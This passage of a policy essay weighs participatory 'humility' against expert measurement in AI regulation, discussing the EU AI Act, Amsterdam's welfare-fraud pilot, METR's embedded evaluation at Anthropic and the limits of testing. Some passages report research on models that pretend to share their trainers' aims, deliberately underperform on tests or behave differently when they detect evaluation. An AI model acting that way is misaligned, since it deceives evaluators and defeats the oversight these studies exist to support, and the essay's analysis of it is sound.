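Supporters of Jasanoff's approach propose that the EU make consultation under Article 27 compulsory, pay affected groups for their time, and require the organization to publish its reply to their objections. Risk measurement could continue alongside these changes. The changes would cost money and delay some useful systems, and the groups that took part might not represent everyone affected.

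### Learning: what regulators do with time

The AI Act provides more ways to learn from experience than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and developers of models with systemic risk have a similar duty. The 2024 text requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under official supervision.

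*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) defends this design, arguing that lawmakers cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance and should not try, because regulators and companies learn by working out what abstract requirements mean in practice. This fits Jasanoff's view of learning, but she would also want to know who takes part. Amodio notes that the Act gives the wider public no way to raise questions about a sandbox. Incident reporting has a related weakness. Companies report only what they recognize as a serious incident, so a gradual loss of trust or privacy may go unreported. Someone must also receive the reports, and Rost notes that 14 of the 27 member states had missed the 2025 deadline for naming any national authority.

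The first big revision of the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026. It added a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on December 2. Legislators can therefore reopen the list of unacceptable purposes within two years, but this harm had been known since at least 2019, when an app called DeepNude attracted worldwide attention. Women were its obvious targets, so asking "who will be hurt?" while drafting the original Act might well have led to the ban sooner.

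The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and companies would have had to comply without them.

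Jasanoff's remark about the 2023 moratorium applies here. A delay could give welfare claimants, job applicants and patients time to say how the rules should work for them. If companies and standards committees use it only to finish their documents, regulators will lose more than a year of evidence about how the duties work.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested an AI system under conditions unusually favorable to humility. The city wanted the system, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. They found that the city had consulted experts, tested for bias and sought the views of welfare recipients, which is more than Article 27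 would require.

City officials gave a reasonable answer about purpose. They hoped to catch mistakes before paying benefits, investigate fewer people, and treat applicants more fairly than human caseworkers did. The Netherlands had good reason to worry about fairness, because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of childcare-benefit fraud. But the officials had framed the problem as finding suspicious applications. They might instead have tried to make the forms easier to complete correctly, or to find people who were not claiming money they were owed.

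The people who might be hurt had a forum, the Participation Council, which included welfare recipients and their advocates. It opposed the project because its members feared discrimination and more suspicion of people who already faced a good deal of it. The city heard these objections but went ahead. The city stood to benefit most, by saving money and staff time, although honest applicants would also gain if the model reduced the number of investigations.

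The developers tried hard to make the model fair. They used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. A bias test still showed that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The team then reweighted the training records, and the gap shrank.

In 2023 the city tried the revised model on roughly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project late that year.

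The Participation Council objected to treating people as suspects at all, an issue that no bias test could have settled. Such a test compares how a system treats different groups, so a model that wrongly flagged people in every group at the same rate would pass. The council's members also knew what an investigation meant for someone waiting for money to live on, which an error rate does not show.

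The tests produced facts that discussion could not have. The council was right to fear discrimination, but it took a pilot to show that a correction for one bias would be followed by another against women and Dutch citizens. The pilot had few people in each group, so the exact size of that bias was uncertain. The finding that the model did no better than caseworkers was more damaging, because it defeated the city's case for the project. Officials had gone ahead despite the council's objections and stopped only after seeing the pilot's results.

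## The case for measurement and expert assessment, and where the two sides part

Supporters of expert assessment want evidence as decisive as the results of Amsterdam's pilot, but about the most capable AI models. They want it before release because they fear harms much larger than a wrongly flagged application. They rely on AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They also want thresholds, agreed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Finally, they want skilled assessors with enough access to judge whether the tests are informative.

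### Why some risks call for specialists

Whether a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon is a technical question. Nobody has suffered this harm yet, so nobody can report on it from experience, and nearly everyone is at risk. A citizens' panel could not determine the size of the risk, though it could decide how much of it to accept.

Specialists can sometimes find dangerous flaws in an AI system before its release. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from a think tank on European policy, the British government's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. They would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and the fixes were in place by the release. Jasanoff's four questions would not have led anyone to those flaws.

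The speed of AI progress is another reason to rely on measurement and expert assessment. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, even a quick public consultation of five months would end with models handling tasks about 2.6 times as long as when it began.

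Thresholds also have a political use. If a company has published which test result would worry it, it will find that result harder to explain away. Governments that disagree about AI in general may still agree on what to do if a model passes a particular test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept this point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, although they doubt that evaluations can show a model to be safe.

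### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account publicly for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Assessors inside the company can see this information and report their conclusions.

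Anthropic requires assessors to have the expertise to recognize when an evaluation has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to share its trainers' aims. It also requires them to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company.

METR published two assessments three weeks later. It estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the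 company's own early-warning threshold.

This supports giving outside assessors deep access. METR had read a private version of the risk report along with extensive internal data, and it publicly disagreed with the company that had given it access. The disagreement also shows that applying a threshold takes judgment, since two groups of experts looked at much the same evidence and could not agree on whether the models had crossed it.

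Outsiders are poorly placed to judge who was right. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and list what it had to leave out, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to take the central findings on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

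How far METR deserves that trust was already in dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before the access began. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

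METR's willingness to contradict the company is some evidence against the charge that it is too close, but it does not answer the point about authority. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded assessors may see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way to pay for them.

A government body does not necessarily do better. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think highly of the British institute but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. A law that gave public assessors access to the models, and let them read what companies redact, would fix much of this without appealing to humility.

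Jasanoff's questions would still be open. METR was assessing how much AI speeds up research and how likely a catastrophe is, and Anthropic had written the threshold. The assessment did not cover who gains from faster AI research or whether anyone outside the industry wants it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues more broadly that AI risk management is settling into practices that suit large technology companies and their technical experts, and that these practices will not reduce harm enough.

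### Can anyone measure AI risks in advance?

METR's time horizons offer a rare chance to check a forecast. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The best model of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, measured by how long the tasks took people. Over the previous six years, the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months.

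At that pace, the length would have doubled about 2.9 times in the 20 months to November 2026, reaching a little over 7 hours. METR reported up to 27 hours, nearly four times as much. Growing from 1 hour to 27 over that period at a steady rate means doubling about every 4.2 months. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to new and harder tasks.

The 2025 paper had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. Someone who assumed a doubling every four months on that basis would have predicted 32 hours, which is close to the actual figure. So the measurements showed regulators the right direction of change and, on one reading, roughly the right size. Choosing between the readings required judgment, and a regulator who trusted the longer, apparently safer record would have been badly unprepared.

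A time horizon also measures only ability, which is one part of risk. The same 27 hours of software work might repair a hospital's network or break into it. A success rate of one half would frustrate an employer, but an attacker who can try again needs to succeed only once.

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the more basic objection that an evaluation can set only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a failure may mean only that the evaluators didn't find the right way to ask.

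In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo was tested on exploiting a common type of software flaw and succeeded in 5% of cases. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it succeeded in 71% of cases at the first attempt and in all of them when it could retry. Treating the first result as a ceiling would have understated the model's success rate with retries by a factor of twenty.

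Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could work against misuse. Evaluators would only have to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and a company can help them by providing versions without safety training. This supports giving evaluators the kind of access METR now has. The argument fails if someone steals the model, and it does not extend to a model that pursues its own aims, which might use abilities no evaluator had found or deliberately do badly on the test.

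Later work has made the worry that models behave differently when tested more concrete. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This removes one reason for assuming that models can't behave differently when they notice a test, though it doesn't show that they do. Models have become far more capable since then.

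Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, add that measures become less reliable with use. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they are being assessed begin to work toward the measure instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers did this when they wrote software that detected an emissions test and cut emissions until the test ended. In AI, the developers of GPT-4 disclosed that parts of several standard tests were in its training data, so a higher score could mean either that the model was better or that it had seen the questions.

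The article overstates how directly evaluation changes models. It says that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation "while they are being evaluated", with no intermediate step. A model normally changes when its developers train it further, on that test or on similar ones, rather than during the test itself. An outside assessor can interrupt this process by keeping the questions secret. The article's advice still holds. Regulators should use several measures that counterbalance one another, check regularly whether each still tracks what it stands for, and let any measure lapse if nobody has revalidated it.

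Jasanoff's 2003 charge that predictive methods fail to account for uncertainty is therefore strong against a company that treats a test as proof of safety because it found no dangerous capability. The charge has little force when an assessor reports that a model can do something dangerous. But nothing in this evidence favors public participation as the remedy. Barnett and Thiergart see the limits of testing as a reason for more caution about building the systems at all.

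### Does participation add knowledge, or only legitimacy?

If public participation only makes decisions more acceptable, regulators can have experts assess a system first and consult the public afterward, much as Collins and Evans would reserve technical judgments for people with relevant expertise. But if participation also uncovers facts the experts missed, consulting the public late makes the assessment worse.

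In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) argue that public involvement uncovers facts. AI systems adapt to the people around them, so an evaluator who does not know the setting may measure the wrong thing. They recommend involving people with direct experience of a system in designing the evaluation, collecting the data and interpreting the results. HRDAG, the human-rights research group that Price directs, presents this involvement as improving scientific quality in *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025).

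The philosopher Chloé de Canson gives a more general reason in *The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science*. She describes groups of lay people whose shared experience lets them detect errors that professional scientists have made. She argues that science does better to the extent that it takes up such criticism, but that it does not take it up spontaneously. These are arguments about what participation could add, and they don't establish how often it does so.

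A Dutch study comes closer to a test. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with a pseudonymous city that publishes a register of its algorithms, with 18 in use. They chose Avola, a program that turns welfare law into a set of rules and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant qualifies. They examined whether people outside the city government could use the register to work out how Avola might hurt someone. The study does not cite Jasanoff, but this question is close to hers about vulnerability.

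The researchers recruited eight people. Four worked for the city, two for municipal ombudsmen, who handle residents' complaints, and two for civil society organizations. Six of them attended three-hour workshops, where each marked what was missing or unclear on a large printed map of Avola and everything around it, drafted mainly from the register. The researchers merged the six maps and ran a type of safety analysis that engineers developed for industries such as aviation. It traces how an accident can follow from a failure of control even when no part breaks.

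People added different things to the map depending on where they worked. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve such systems. Civil society staff asked who had carried out the risk assessments, when, and for which version of the software, since the register recorded only that the assessments existed. The ombudsman staff added least and doubted the exercise. One objected that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and another observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

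The researchers then worked out four ways things could go wrong. In one, which grew out of an ombudsman employee's remark, a government database holds out-of-date information, Avola gives the wrong answer, and a caseworker who believes that the program simply applies the law refuses benefits to someone entitled to them. In another, the city handles complaints one at a time and never notices that they form a pattern. In the other two, an ombudsman and a court cannot get enough information to examine the system.

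The authors conclude that they could not have seen these hazards from the register alone. The register is a weak comparison, because an entry is a short public summary. They did not compare the workshops with a safety analysis by experts who had full access, and some of their most telling evidence came from the city's internal documents. In those documents, the city was asked how it measured Avola's errors and answered that errors happened but were too marginal to quantify. The hazards are also hypothetical, since they found nobody whom Avola had harmed.

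No benefit claimants took part, either. The outsiders were professionals who work with algorithms or complaints, and the researchers chose them partly because they can use technical information. So the study supports the limited claim that people with different jobs notice different gaps, and that an expert team that leaves them out will probably miss some. It doesn't show what claimants would have added. One of the gaps was a missing error rate, so the participants' doubts led to a demand for measurement.

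Knowledge of this kind also has to reach the people who write the rules. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) examines two bodies meant to connect researchers with government: the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up, and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network convened by the research institute where three of the paper's four authors work. Officials often urge researchers who study the social side of AI to "translate" their findings into simpler language. The paper finds that simpler language is not enough, and that influence depends on relationships researchers build with policymakers over time.

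Their study concerns academics, so it is only indirect evidence about the public. But if professional researchers need standing relationships to be heard, a welfare claimant who attends one consultation is unlikely to have much influence. The relationships are also fragile. NIST has since renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and directed it toward innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

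### Acting before the evidence is in

Regulators often have to decide while tests are inconclusive and consultations are incomplete. Three groups of scholars start from roughly this position but give different advice.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), warn against waiting for proof of harm before regulating. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to put off regulation. AI companies also hold much of the evidence. The paper therefore recommends that governments begin with rules that produce information, such as registration of models, independent assessment, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

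They picked cases in which the danger turned out to be real and left out the false alarms, which a fair count would include. The omission matters less because a duty to report is far less burdensome than a ban if the alarm is false. Their proposal also suits the kind of ignorance that worried Pamuk, where somebody could have found out and chose not to. It gives less guidance on what a regulator should do if the reports are ambiguous, as much of METR's evidence from Anthropic was.

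Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), would put resilience first. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new tools. They think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, and that restricting powerful models to a few companies could make matters worse by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. They would rather strengthen defenses, such as cybersecurity, that limit harm from any source, and build technical expertise in government.

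Much of this is worth doing whatever happens, but doing it in time is difficult. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed concerns work inside a laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast concerns adoption outside it, so both could be right. But hospitals and water companies replace their software slowly, and attackers may adopt a new model faster than defenders do.

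Gasser and colleagues want regulation designed so that regulators learn as they go. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks makers of AI medical devices to plan in advance how each device will change after approval and how they will check each change. Gasser and colleagues would add regular reviews in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure, questions very close to Jasanoff's. The approach depends on society surviving the mistakes it learns from, and on regulators having a new measure ready when the old one expires. The EU's late technical standards show how easily the second condition could fail.

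METR found that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. That finding could support several responses. A cautious regulator would halt further training until the company showed that it was safe, arguing that nobody understands where the acceleration leads. Another would hold off on new rules, arguing that nobody knows enough to write good ones. A third would let the work continue under close watch, arguing that this is how people learn what they don't yet know. All three responses are humble in Jasanoff's sense of admitting what nobody knows, so humility is not a basis for choosing between them.

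Jasanoff's questions would improve each of these decisions. Asking who will be hurt shows whether the people who bear the risk have agreed to it, and asking how we can know shows whether a trial would reveal the harm in time. A regulator also needs a view on which mistake would be worse and whether anyone could undo it. Amsterdam could sensibly run a trial of its welfare model because the city could reopen a wrongly flagged application. Nobody could undo the spread of a pathogen, so a trial would be reckless in that case, even if officials were equally ignorant in both.
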